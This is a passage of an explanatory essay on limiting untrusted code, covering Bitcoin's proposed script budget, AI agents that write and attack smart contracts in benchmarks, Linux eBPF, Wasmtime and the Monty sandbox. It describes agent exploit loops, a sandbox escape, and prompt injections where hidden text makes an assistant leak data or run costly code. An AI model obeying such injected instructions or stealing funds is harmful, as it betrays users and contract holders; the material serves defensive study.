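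Before submitting the drafts, Russell and Moik raised the charges for hashing and copying after benchmarking on "a wider array of machines" (Russell, 2026, *Submission of varops budget and tapscript leaf 0xc2 BIPS*). Hashing the same amount of data now uses 2.6 times as large a share of the budget as it did in November. A full block can therefore hash 800 megabytes, down from about 2.1 gigabytes under the earlier charges.

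After this increase, BIP 440's description of its examples as "always less restrictive than current rules" no longer holds for every script. For example, seven one-byte instructions that copy three 520-byte items, then hash and drop each copy, use 82,680 units but add only 70,000 to the budget. A script that repeats these instructions can fill a block today, but would run out of budget under BIP 440. The loss seems harmless, because the pattern has no known purpose except to waste time.

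The charges may change again. Moik submitted his most recently merged changes in June, in *Script Restoration BIPs* (jmoik, 2026). They clarified how to round lengths and corrected the definition of OP_RIGHT, but left the cost of doubling as it was. b10c's *Recent Issues and PRs* lists another submission by Moik, dated 16 November 2026, that would revise the costs using new measurements. Both BIPs are still drafts, and nobody has scheduled a soft fork for them.

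### When people have a reason to make slow blocks

The sharpest criticism in the benchmarking thread was about the target rather than the individual charges. Blocks with 80,000 signature checks are legal today but almost never occur, because nobody has a use for them. Once scripts can do general calculations, people may fill blocks with slow scripts because they are useful.

Segregated Witness made four-megabyte blocks possible in 2017, but miners had little reason to make one until people started storing pictures and other files in transactions. The critic did not want slow blocks, which were already possible, to become profitable in the same way.

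The critic suggested basing the budget on a block full of fairly normal transactions. About 3,300 transactions fit into a block if each spends two coins and each coin needs two signatures. Such a block requires roughly 13,000 signature checks, a sixth of the number Russell and Moik started from.

Moik had already argued that a tighter budget would do nothing to stop attackers, who could just use older kinds of script. This is true but doesn't address a concern about honest users. The critic added that a stricter limit is easiest to set for new features, since tightening the rules for old scripts could make somebody's coins unspendable.

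A co-author of the BIP replied in the benchmarking thread that real scripts would run much faster than the charges imply. The charge for addition assumes that the result is longer than either input and that the node has to copy it to a new place in memory, which rarely happens. The co-author could not find any numbers that made division as slow as its charge allows. The test software also multiplies by the method taught in schools, and faster methods exist. The co-author wrote that even if the worst case became common, 80,000 signature checks take 1.9 seconds on a 2023 laptop, which "seems reasonable".

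The critic still found that too slow. The same laptop would need about 300 milliseconds for 13,000 checks. A limit of one or two seconds would be acceptable if it applied to a cheap rented server or a refurbished office computer, which someone might well use to build blocks.

There is little evidence yet about how people would use the budget. Moik tested one demanding program, which verifies a zero-knowledge proof using OP_CAT. It runs about 3 million instructions across 72 transactions and fills 88% of a block, but it used only 0.03% of the block's budget as it then stood and ran in about 10 milliseconds. However, it needs so many instructions, each taking little computation, because it was written for a Script without multiplication or large items. Moik acknowledged that programs written for the new opcodes could require far more computation.

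I think the critic has the stronger argument. The fee for a transaction's block space is the same whether its script uses all 10 million units of its budget or none, so nobody has a reason to write a faster script unless the script would otherwise exceed the budget.

### How this differs from gas

An Ethereum sender buys gas separately, but a Bitcoin sender would get the budget with the block space and could increase it only by making the transaction larger. For example, a script that needs 12 million units could run in a transaction of weight 1,200 but not 1,000, so the sender of the smaller transaction could add another output and pay for the extra space.

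The sender of an Ethereum transaction that runs out of gas still pays the fee, but a Bitcoin transaction that exceeded its budget would be invalid, as it would on Bitcoin Cash, so no miner could include it in a block and collect its fee.

A computing budget inconveniences honest users very little. A script's result depends on the transaction and the coins it spends, so the sender can run it first and see exactly how much computation it will use. An Ethereum sender has to estimate this amount, because other people's transactions may change a contract's data before the program runs.

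But an attacker could make nodes waste computation. Nodes relay transactions with a weight of up to 400,000, a tenth of a block. On the 2023 laptop, a script that uses the whole budget of such a transaction would take about 190 milliseconds and could then fail at the last instruction. The critic in the thread worried that a stream of these transactions could delay new blocks, although nodes could mostly avoid the problem by checking blocks and transactions in parallel. Ethereum's block builders have a similar problem with transactions they run and then have to discard.

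Tying the budget to weight makes things easier for miners. Moik also posted the benchmarks to a mailing list, under the name Julian (2025), in *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (GSR)*. Russell O'Connor, who designed the Simplicity language, replied that a miner should have to consider only one limit when filling a block, which was also one reason for tapscript's signature budget. O'Connor thought the test software applied both the new budget and tapscript's old signature budget, but Moik explained that the new one replaces the old one in the new kind of script.

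A transaction can still contain both old tapscript inputs and inputs of the new kind. Each old input gets a signature budget based on its own size, and its bytes also count towards the weight that determines the new budget. An attacker could fill most of a block with old inputs that check signatures, then add one small new input to use up the new budget. The small input would need little more than a kilobyte of script to make a two-megabyte item by doubling about 20 times, then copy and hash it about 360 times.

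Moik recognized in August 2026 that mixing inputs in this way could double the time it takes to check a block. In *BIP 440/441*, jmoik (2026) proposed describing the problem in the BIP instead of complicating the budget formula. Moik withdrew that text in October as outdated and promised a replacement. The 14 benchmarks tested one opcode pattern at a time, so they would not have revealed the problem.

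### Calculating the cost before running the program

Under BIP 440, a node can detect that a script is over budget only by running it until the budget is gone. O'Connor explains in Julian's mailing-list thread that Simplicity uses the same kind of budget as tapscript, but calculates a program's computing requirements before running it. Simplicity is in use on Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin.

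This is possible because Simplicity, like Clarity, has no open-ended loops. A node can add up the costs of a program's parts and reject the program if the total exceeds the budget, before running any of it, so an attacker can't make the node do 190 milliseconds of work for free. But a cost calculated in advance has to cover the slowest way the program could run, so it may be higher than the actual cost.

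A similar analysis could work for many scripts under BIP 440, since they have no loops either. Russell and Moik expect that it will be possible to prove that large classes of scripts stay within the budget whatever data the spender supplies. Such a proof would be valuable to anyone locking up money for years, who needs to know that the script will stay within the budget when the money is eventually spent.

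Loops make this kind of analysis harder. In Dreyzehner's example, the number of turns equals the number of coins in the transaction, which is easy to see. In other scripts, the number of turns may depend on a calculation inside the loop, so a node may have to run the loop to count them.

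## AI systems that write and attack smart contracts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a contract from a short description. They can also work as agents, which run programs, read the results and choose what to try next. An agent can search a contract for a way to take its money. Gas does little to slow this search, because anyone can copy a blockchain onto their own computer, test attacks there as often as they like, and pay gas only for the one that works.

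### Contracts written by models

*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) tested 1,033 Solidity contracts written by three models. Each model received 34 requests, worded as a junior developer might word them, about ten times each. The contracts were then checked with Slither, a program that looks for more than 100 known patterns of error.

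| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with at least one alert | 47.4% | 53.2% | over 75% |
| Average length | 33 lines | 59 lines | 222 lines |
| Alerts per 1,000 lines | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| High-severity alerts | 24 | 41 | 16 |

Sonnet looks worst in the first row mainly because it wrote much longer contracts. It had the fewest alerts per line and the fewest serious alerts.

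Do and colleagues conclude that about half of the contracts have a vulnerability, which is more than their data can support. A Slither alert means that code matches a suspicious pattern, and someone still has to check whether it is a real flaw. About 80% of the alerts were low severity and 81 were high severity, so at most 8% of the contracts had a high-severity alert. But Slither can't detect a bad pricing formula or most other errors in business logic. The study did not include human-written contracts for the same requests, so its figures don't show whether the models did better or worse than people.

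*Beyond Code Similarity* (2025) tested how model-written code behaves. Four models rewrote 500 functions from real contracts. Without examples, only 20% to 26% of the results behaved the same as the original. Giving the models similar code to consult helped considerably. The generated code usually looked right, but it was simpler than the original and used less gas, often because the model had left out input checks.

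A developer who chooses between two versions of a contract by gas use could pick the less safe one, such as a token contract without a balance check.

Both studies used models from 2025, so their rates are probably out of date. They also looked at errors in code that was never deployed on a live network, so they don't measure how much money such errors have cost.

### How an agent learns from failed attacks

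*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that uses a general-purpose model to attack smart contracts. The model can fetch a contract's source code and read its stored data. It then writes an attack as a small program, which A1 runs on a copy of the blockchain. If the attack makes no profit, A1 gives the model a record of the run and the model tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

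In one case, the first attempt failed because the attacker lacked a permission. The second failed because there was no market for the tokens involved. On the third, the attacker cashed in the tokens another way and made 2.36 ether.

Language models often report flaws that don't exist. A1 addresses this by counting an attack only if the attacker ends up with more money than they started with.

Gervais and Zhou tested their system, A1, with six models on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. At least one model succeeded in attacking 26 of them. On a standard set of 27 thefts, A1 succeeded on 63%, compared with 37% for an older automated tool that doesn't use a language model. The simulated thefts added up to $9.33 million, but one contract accounted for 92% of that, and five yielded almost nothing. An attempt cost between $0.01 and $3.59, depending on the model.

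The models' training data may have included accounts of these thefts. But three of the 26 took place after the training cutoff of at least one successful model, so memorization cannot explain all the results.

### From half the contracts to all twelve

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes connected with the AI company Anthropic, published a larger test called SCONE-bench. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to attack a copy of each contract, and its best result from eight attempts counts. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

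Another test used only thefts from after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not rely on memory. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, succeeded on 13 of the 20. Three models together took up to $4.6 million. The amount the best model could take had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but that trend is less steady than it sounds because two contracts supplied 92% of the money.

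OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that the company released in February with the investment firm Paradigm. The test contains 117 smart contract flaws from 40 audits, mostly public competitions to find errors in a contract. Agents have to find the flaws, repair them, or use some of them to take money. On the last task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71%, up from 33% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

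Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports best scores of 45.6% and 41.5% respectively, based on an earlier count of 120 flaws. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the set and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

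These results are already out of date. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reran SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported since the start of the year (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

| Test | Targets | Success | Simulated money taken | Cost per attempt |
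|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 2025 | 36 contracts | 26, by at least one of six models | $9.33 million | $0.01 to $3.59 |
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 405 contracts | 207, by at least one of ten models | $550.1 million | $1.22, in a separate scan of new contracts |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | some of 117 flaws | 71% score, best model | not measured | not stated |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 contracts | 12, best model | $35 million | not stated |

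The May test can't show whether later models are better attackers, because no model can exploit more than all 12. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, does at least as well as Mythos 5 and substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on nearly all of the more general hacking tests.

### A test in which every attack failed

In March, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reported a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, too recent to be in any of their models' training data. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%). But when five agents tried to exploit the flaws in all 22 cases, with up to six hours for each, all 110 attempts failed.

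OpenAI and its partners had concluded that finding a flaw is the main difficulty and exploiting it is comparatively easy. Peng and colleagues argue that this holds only for the tidy problems in EVMbench. On real contracts, their agents spent most of their time reading code and often gave up after several failed transactions. They had particular trouble combining loans, permissions and trades across several contracts.

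I doubt we can infer much about the models themselves from the zero. All five were newer than Opus 4.5, which had succeeded on 13 of 20 recent thefts in SCONE-bench, but they faced harder conditions. SCONE-bench gives the agent a million units of the network's currency at the start, a list of the contract's balances, and eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made their agents look up the balances and obtain the tokens for the attack. A real thief can borrow the money with a flash loan, so providing it isn't absurd, but it removes one of the steps on which Peng and colleagues' agents failed.

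A model's score also depends on how it is run. Peng and colleagues ran the same models in different agent programs, and the share of flaws each model detected varied by up to five percentage points. Asking one model to reason for longer made its attacks less successful. A model's failure to exploit a contract is therefore weak evidence that the contract is safe, because the same model might succeed with a different setup.

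### What it costs to find a contract worth robbing

All the contracts in these tests were already known to have flaws, but a real attacker has to find such contracts among thousands of sound ones. Searching is worthwhile if a typical theft brings in more than

cost per attempt / (share of contracts with a flaw × chance of exploiting it)

Gervais and Zhou assume that one contract in 1,000 has a suitable flaw. Their most expensive model cost $3.59 per attempt and succeeded 54% of the time. Dividing that cost by the success rate and by the share of flawed contracts gives about $6,600 per successful attack. Their more detailed simulation gives $6,000.

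They put the figure at $60,000 for defenders, meaning outsiders who report flaws for a reward, which is normally much smaller than the amount at risk. If the reward is a tenth of that amount, the contract has to hold ten times as much for the search to be profitable as it would for an attacker.

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues measured the cost by having two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two exploitable contracts, together worth $3,694. One pass with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The profit would have been only $218, but the search was crude, and an attacker could skip many unpromising contracts. The price of running a model of a given ability has also been falling.

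Other people also found the two flaws. Four days after the agents discovered one of them, a thief used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money from the other contract and returned it to its owners.

Gervais and Zhou estimate from past attacks that a defender who detects a flaw immediately has an 86% to 89% chance of acting before a thief. After a week's delay, the chance falls to between 6% and 21%. These estimates assume that only defenders have A1. If thieves use similar tools, defenders will probably have less time.

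Attackers don't have the tenfold advantage over a contract's own developers. At the rate Xiao and colleagues measured, an attacker has to scan about 1,400 contracts to find one worth robbing, while a developer only has to scan their own contract before releasing it, and all the money it will hold is at stake.

### Auditing with the same tools

The developer's difficulty is that one remaining flaw may be enough for a thief. If an agent finds each serious flaw with a probability of 60%, and a contract has four of them, the agent finds all four only

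0.6<sup>4</sup> ≈ 13%

of the time. (This treats the flaws as independent.) An attacker can be content with whichever flaws turn up, in whichever contracts.

Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* reports how well agents did in 2026 at the developer's task of finding flaws. Dedaub, which sells audits, chose eight audits that its staff had completed before they used AI, and had agents audit the same code without seeing the reports. The original auditors had found 61 serious flaws. The table covers the six contracts or projects written in Solidity, which had 22 of those flaws.

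| Share of serious flaws found | June 2026 | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship model with a short instruction | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All agents together | 59% | 73% |

The newer flagship models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did better with a single instruction than June's best agents did with elaborate ones. The most elaborate agent still did best, but Dedaub reran it on only four of the six Solidity audits. That agent cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a flagship model alone.

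Across eight audits, the agents together found 17 of the 22 critical and high-severity flaws but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. The flaws they missed tended to concern business logic, accounting, or what the project was supposed to do. The agents also found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed, two of them high severity. People and agents seem to overlook different things, so using both should work better than using either alone, though Dedaub did not test this.

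Agents can also help with proofs. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden, a new virtual machine with its own language and almost no tools for examining it. Over six months, AI agents built the tools and a model of the machine in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The work produced 95 proofs that parts of Miden's core library are correct. The tools also found a missing check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal from account holders.

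If agents do most of the work on such proofs, many more projects could afford them. But somebody still has to state what the contract should do, and in Dedaub's test the agents were weakest on flaws that depend on that intent.

### More programs than people can review

People could not review most contracts even before models wrote many of them. Xiao and colleagues counted 9,437,874 new contracts on BNB Chain between April and October 2025, or more than 50,000 a day. Most hold little or nothing. The team scanned 2,849 of them, all recently traded tokens with published source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

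Each of Dedaub's eight audits took at least two people four days. At that rate, auditing the 2,849 contracts would take one person about a century. The agents' scan cost less than $3,500, though it was far less thorough than an audit.

The number of programs matters much less to nodes, because the gas limit protects them however many contracts there are and whoever wrote them. But that protection depends on the gas schedule, which automated search could also test. A system like A1 could score programs by how long they run per unit of gas, instead of by how much they steal, and let a model improve them after each run. Perez and Livshits's genetic algorithm found very slow contracts without understanding the programs it altered, so a model that can read the node's source code ought to do better. The tests described here provide no direct evidence for this, because they all reward finding flaws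 or taking money. Thieves have less reason to look for slow programs, which earn them nothing directly. The developers who set gas prices have more reason to look, and could run the same search before each upgrade.

Hiding the source code is another possible defence, since agents do best when they can read it. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) tests a tool that adds indirect steps between a contract's published code and the code that carries out its functions. Agents often succeeded anyway, but they needed more time and more tool calls. They had the most trouble when they had to recognize that another contract had created the one they were examining. The defence seems fragile, because an attacker could tell the agent to check for this. It also makes the contract harder for honest users to inspect.

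### Would a stricter language help?

One of the two new flaws that Xiao and colleagues found came from a missing keyword. A developer had written a function to calculate a user's reward but had not marked it as read-only, and Solidity lets a function change a contract's data unless it is marked that way. Each time someone called the function, the contract credited them with more tokens. If functions were read-only by default, the compiler would have rejected the code. The other flaw was a missing check on who should receive some fees, which a programmer could forget in almost any language.

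Among 48 contracts exploited since January 2025, Xiao and colleagues found practically no correlation between the complexity of the code and the amount stolen. The amount depended mainly on how much money the contract held. Because the sample included only exploited contracts, it doesn't show whether simple contracts are exploited less often.

The two studies of model-written code tested only Solidity, so they can't show whether models make fewer mistakes in a restricted language such as Clarity. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same tasks in both languages and counting the confirmed flaws in each.

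Dedaub's results offer a little evidence about reviewing code in different languages. In the only project written in Move, the agents together found 9 of 28 serious flaws, or 32%, compared with 73% in Solidity. That project's flaws may have been unusually subtle. The agents had found only three of them in June, and Mansouri suggests that the newer models have had more training on less common languages. If so, a new restricted language might rule out some mistakes, but models would at first have seen few programs in it and might make more of the mistakes it still allows.

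## Limits on model-written code outside blockchains

Language models also write programs that run on ordinary computers. A shopping assistant might write a few lines of Python that look up two prices and subtract one from the other, and the company that operates it runs them before anybody has read them. According to Pydantic's *Monty*, which introduces a tool for running such code, models often work faster, more cheaply and more reliably by writing code than by requesting one lookup at a time.

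A company that runs model-written code is, like a blockchain node, running a program it can't trust, and it can restrict the language or meter the program. But the program runs on a single host, so no other computer has to agree on where it stopped.

### How Linux checks a program before loading it

Linux faced this problem long before models wrote code. Its eBPF system lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to run whenever a certain event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. Everything else on the machine depends on the kernel, so a program that overwrites the wrong memory or never ends can bring the whole machine down. The kernel therefore loads a program only after a component called the verifier has proved it safe.

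The Linux kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes how the verifier simulates the paths a program could take, without real data. For each register (a slot that holds one number), the verifier tracks the range of possible values. If a program reads a byte from a packet and multiplies it by 14, the result is at most 3,570, because a byte is at most 255. Before the program can use that result as a position to read from in the packet, it must compare the position with the packet's end. Otherwise the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet that arrives would be long enough.

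The verifier also controls which kernel functions a program can call. A program that filters packets may be allowed a completely different set of functions from one that traces system activity.

No checker can be right about every program, so the Linux eBPF verifier is supposed to err only by rejecting safe ones. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2020, Manfred Paul showed that it could also accept an unsafe one (CVE-2020-8835). The verifier calculated the wrong range for some 32-bit operations, so it accepted a program that could read and write kernel memory outside its own. An ordinary user could take over the machine with such a program. A tighter limit on running time would not have helped, because the attack depended on which memory the program could reach.

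### From banning loops to timing them

At the end of 2018, the BPF verifier still rejected every program that contained a loop, as Corbet reported in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018). Programs could have at most 4,096 instructions. Like Bitcoin scripts, they ended because they could not jump back to an earlier instruction.

Linux relaxed both rules in 2019. Version 5.2 removed the 4,096-instruction limit for administrators, according to bpfconf (2019), a report on a meeting of kernel developers. Version 5.3 allowed loops. The old limit still applies to users without special privileges (*Did you know? eBPF program size limit*, 2023).

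The new limit is a million instructions simulated by the verifier, so a loop of ten instructions that runs 1,000 times can count as 10,000. Developers could raise the limit because they had made the verifier faster. According to the change that introduced it in the Linux kernel's *bpf* code, simulating a million instructions takes a tenth of a second on a typical machine.

Here the kernel meters the verifier rather than the program. Alexei Starovoitov, who wrote the support for loops, noted in the code that his method "may not find all possible infinite loops". If the verifier misses one, it keeps simulating until it reaches its limit and then rejects the program, so it never has to solve the halting problem.

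Simulating loops pass by pass is wasteful, and nested loops can quickly use up the million instructions. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents a prototype that tries to cover all the passes together. For a loop that counts from 0 to 1,000, the prototype finds that the counter stays between 0 and 999 inside the loop, and it can finish after two visits instead of 1,000.

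Zingerman tested the prototype on 6,705 programs. The existing verifier had simulated more than 10,000 instructions for 382 of them. The prototype cut that count by more than half for 89 of the 382 and by 10% to 50% for another 54. But it rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts. Adopting it as it stands would break those programs, much as Ethereum's repricing broke working contracts.

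Programmers who need more passes can call `bpf_loop`, added in Linux 5.17, which repeats part of a program up to about 8 million times. According to *Loops and Iterators in eBPF*, the verifier checks that part only once, so the repetitions don't count towards its limit of a million instructions.

Sahu and Williams, in *When BPF programs need to die*, show what this permits. Their program uses `bpf_loop` to call a function 1,000 times, and that function uses `bpf_loop` to print "Hello World" 100,000 times. The verifier accepts the program, which takes about two minutes to print the line 100 million times. Nested calls multiply the work in the same way in Buterin's chain of 51 contracts.

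Kernel developers have since started using a clock. Starovoitov (2025), in *Merge branch 'timed-may_goto'*, accepted a change by Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi to a type of loop that had stopped after about 8 million passes. The new version stops after 250 milliseconds instead. Dwivedi timed an empty loop on a server:

| How the kernel limits the loop | Passes before it stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| By counting passes (`may_goto`) | 8,388,608 | 3 milliseconds |
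| By the clock (`timed_may_goto`) | 589,674,932 | 250 milliseconds |
| By counting passes (`bpf_for`) | 8,388,608 | 10 milliseconds |

Reading the clock takes time, so the kernel does it only once every 65,535 passes, or about 9,000 times in this test. The clock lets useful programs run longer, such as one that waits for another to finish with some data. But each function call within a program gets its own allowance, so the whole program can exceed 250 milliseconds. Dwivedi left a limit on the program's total time for later work.

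Such a limit is difficult because the kernel can't always safely kill an eBPF program. The program may hold a lock, which makes other parts of the kernel wait until it has finished with some shared data. *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025) describes a prototype by Juntong Deng that records the locks and other resources each program holds, so that the kernel could release them. One reader of the article objected that releasing a lock halfway through a change could leave the data permanently inconsistent.

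Sahu and Williams propose making the program finish early through its own error handling. The kernel would replace most of the functions the program calls with dummies that immediately return an error, leaving only those that release resources. This depends on programmers handling every error, and a program had no way to detect that it had failed to acquire a lock.

### Counting steps or watching the clock

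Every program in Starlark, the Python-like language used to configure the build tool Bazel, eventually ends, because the language has no `while` loops or recursion and a `for` loop can only go through a finite sequence. But if three nested `for` loops each count to a million, the innermost line runs 10<sup>18</sup> times, which takes more than 300 years at 100 million lines a second. A host that uses the Go version of Starlark can therefore also set a maximum number of steps.

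WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages, has no such restriction on loops. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs outside a browser, can interrupt them using either "fuel" or "epochs". Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* compares the two methods.

Fuel resembles gas. In one example, the host calls a Fibonacci function with larger and larger inputs, refilling the fuel to 10,000 units before each call, until one call uses it all. Most instructions use one unit, whether they are fast or slow. In a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance, developers describe the count as precise at least to the level of a basic block, a stretch of instructions without jumps.

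When the fuel reaches zero, Wasmtime either ends the program or pauses it so that the host can resume or stop it. Ethereum can't pause a program that runs out of gas and resume it with more.

With epochs, the host increases a counter at regular intervals, such as once a second, and the program stops or pauses when the counter reaches its deadline. This slows programs by around 10%. Fuel slows them more, though Wasmtime's documentation doesn't include a figure. A deterministic program given the same fuel always stops at the same instruction, but with the same epoch deadline it may stop at different points on different runs, or finish on some of them.

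Epochs are usually good enough for a company running a chatbot's arithmetic, because they are faster than fuel and the company seldom cares exactly where a runaway program stopped. Fuel is more useful for reproducing a failure exactly. A blockchain can't use epochs or timeouts, because its nodes could stop the same program at different points.

### Monty, a Python for model-written code

Monty is an interpreter for part of the Python language. The software company Pydantic designed it to run code that a model wrote and nobody reviewed. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists what Monty leaves out, including generators (functions that produce results one at a time), metaclasses, the `del` statement and all third-party packages. Monty also leaves out the standard modules for opening network connections, starting other programs and running threads.

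Monty keeps `while` loops and recursion. The features it omits mainly limit what a program can access, and it relies on metering to limit how long a program runs. One simplification makes some programs that would finish in ordinary Python run until they reach a limit. For example, a program in ordinary Python can number the items of an infinite sequence and stop after the tenth, but Monty tries to number them all before continuing.

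Pydantic's *Resource Limits* sets out the main ones:

| What Monty limits | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | none | the program stops, and the host should discard the session |
| Execution time for each piece of code | none | the same |
| Nested function calls | 1,000 | an error, which the program can handle and continue |
| Calls to functions outside Monty | 1,000 per session | the program stops, but the session remains usable |

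Monty checks some operations before running them. For example, `'x' * 10**12` would create a trillion-character string, so Monty calculates the size first and rejects the operation before using any memory. Bitcoin's OP_CAT proposal includes the same precaution.

Monty's time limit does not count time a program spends waiting for an outside function. A program could therefore call slow functions for hours without reaching the limit, so Monty also limits the number of calls. Time spent parsing the source code is not counted either, so Monty limits how deeply the code can nest.

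The interpreter checks the time only at certain points, so a long built-in operation can run past the limit. If the host has set a time limit, it waits one more second by default and then kills the process. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, from August 2026, calls the move to a separate process the biggest change since May. Before the move, a crash in Monty could take down the company's own application.

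Pydantic argues for restricting the language instead of putting ordinary Python in a container because it is faster. In its own tests, starting Monty and running ten commands took 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 900 for the container system Docker and 200 for Python in Wasmtime. The comparison favours Monty because its process had already been started, while the others started from nothing. The others also had to rerun all the earlier commands for each new one, so they ran 55 commands instead of ten. Still, a difference of more than a hundredfold would be hard to explain by these choices alone.

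### Breaking out of Monty

In spring 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from the machine running Monty. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs did it in less than 48 hours by combining two bugs (Hewitt, 2026, *Hack Monty*).

The attacker sorted a list with a specially written function. During the sort, this function triggered Monty's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. The collector wrongly treated the list as unused and freed it. The attacker put other data in its place, which Monty still treated as the list, and could then run any code on the machine.

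Monty's developers wrote it in Rust, whose compiler normally rules out such errors, but they had switched off its checks in a few places marked `unsafe`. One of these places depended on the garbage collector working correctly. As with the OP_LSHIFT crash in 2010, the software mishandled a permitted operation.

Pydantic fixed the bug, and nobody escaped in a second round that began at the end of May. Hewitt sees one vulnerability in about 1.5 million requests as a credit to Monty's design, but the number of requests is weak evidence because many may have repeated the same attempts. When Pydantic announced the second round, it acknowledged that the requests had not covered every possible attack.

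A third round in August had limits of 10 megabytes of memory and 5 seconds of execution, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty*. These limits protect the server from overload, but they would probably not stop an attack like Kwan's, which needs only a short program and little time to run.

### The functions a host hands over

A Monty program starts with no access to files, the network or other programs. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the host can supply functions for the program to call, which run outside Monty with all the host's permissions. If the host supplies a function that fetches any web address, the program can contact any website.

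One of Pydantic's examples gives a program access to a bank account with a balance of 100. The program can call `withdraw` but not `close`, and it withdraws 30, leaving 70. But `withdraw` subtracts whatever amount it receives, so the program could also withdraw 1,000 and leave a balance of −900. The example is only meant to show how to grant access, but it has the same flaw as a token contract that doesn't check the sender's balance. Monty controls which functions a program can call, but whoever writes those functions has to check the amounts.

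CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, also controls what data each outside call may use. A model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL's interpreter labels data by its source and checks the labels against the host's rules before each call.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to send email. An attacker hides instructions in a document the assistant reads, and the assistant sends private data in a plausible-looking message. A sandbox that permits email would let the message through. CaMeL can block it based on where the data came from.

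*Operationalizing CaMeL* also argues that CaMeL's Python is still too hard to analyse before it runs. A variable can hold a number and later hold text, errors can send the program down unexpected paths, and a program can inspect its own structure. The paper proposes replacing the language with a smaller one that has only bounded loops and simple conditions. This is a design proposal, and models may be less reliable in a new language they have rarely seen, a problem Dedaub's audits hinted at.

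### Who pays for a wasteful program

On Ethereum, a wasteful program costs its sender money. When an AI model writes a program, the model chooses what to run, but the user or the company pays. A higher price therefore does not deter the model unless somebody has trained or instructed it to save money, whereas a hard limit stops the program regardless of who pays.

Whoever pays to run a program may not have wanted it. A web page can contain hidden instructions for an assistant to run a long calculation, and the page's author pays nothing for it. Yaish and colleagues studied similar attacks on Ethereum, in which the attacker makes block builders run computations but doesn't pay for them.

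A limit on each program is not enough if the model can keep writing new ones. Monty's time limits restart with every piece of code, so with a limit of one second, a model that submits 1,000 pieces can use almost 17 minutes. Pydantic leaves the host to add up the time and end the session. Ethereum's base fee discourages such repetition. A company can instead set a total limit for each task or user and stop running code when it is reached.

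Prices can still influence users, since someone who pays for computing time has a reason to choose a more economical model or set a lower limit. But they make that choice before the model writes the program, so they have to rely on how the model usually writes programs and can't judge each one separately.

Monty also hides the remaining budget from the program, as Akhunov's "oil" proposal would have done on Ethereum. Programs then can't depend on a particular number, so the host can change its limits without breaking them, though a program may still fail if the new limit gives it too little time.

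### What a clock can and cannot replace

Much of Ethereum's trouble with gas prices comes from having to estimate how long each operation takes. A single host can measure the time directly. If an operation is 100 times slower than expected, a host with a one-second limit still stops the program after about a second, provided it can kill the process. The attacks of 2016 would have been much less serious on such a host.

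A program limited by clock time can run out of time just because the machine is busy. On Linux, Monty can instead count only the processor time the program uses. It then also needs an ordinary deadline, because a program that is stuck waiting uses no processor time.

Stopping a program partway also causes more problems outside a blockchain. When an Ethereum transaction runs out of gas, every node undoes its changes. When a Monty program exceeds its memory or time limit, Pydantic does not guarantee the state of its data and advises the host to discard the session. Discarding the session does not undo anything the program did through outside functions. If the program took 30 from one account and ran out of time before paying it into another, the money is missing until somebody notices. A host that lets model-written programs change important records needs its own way to undo half-finished work,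 such as a database that applies either all the changes or none.

### Programs that come with a proof

A host could also ask the author to prove that a program stays within its limits. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this approach in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. They attached safety proofs to programs that filtered network packets, and checking a proof took one to three milliseconds. Finding a proof can be hard, but that work falls to the author, and the host only has to check that each step follows from the rules.

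A proof can cover running time as well. Consider this loop:

`i = 0`
`while i < 1000: i = i + 1`

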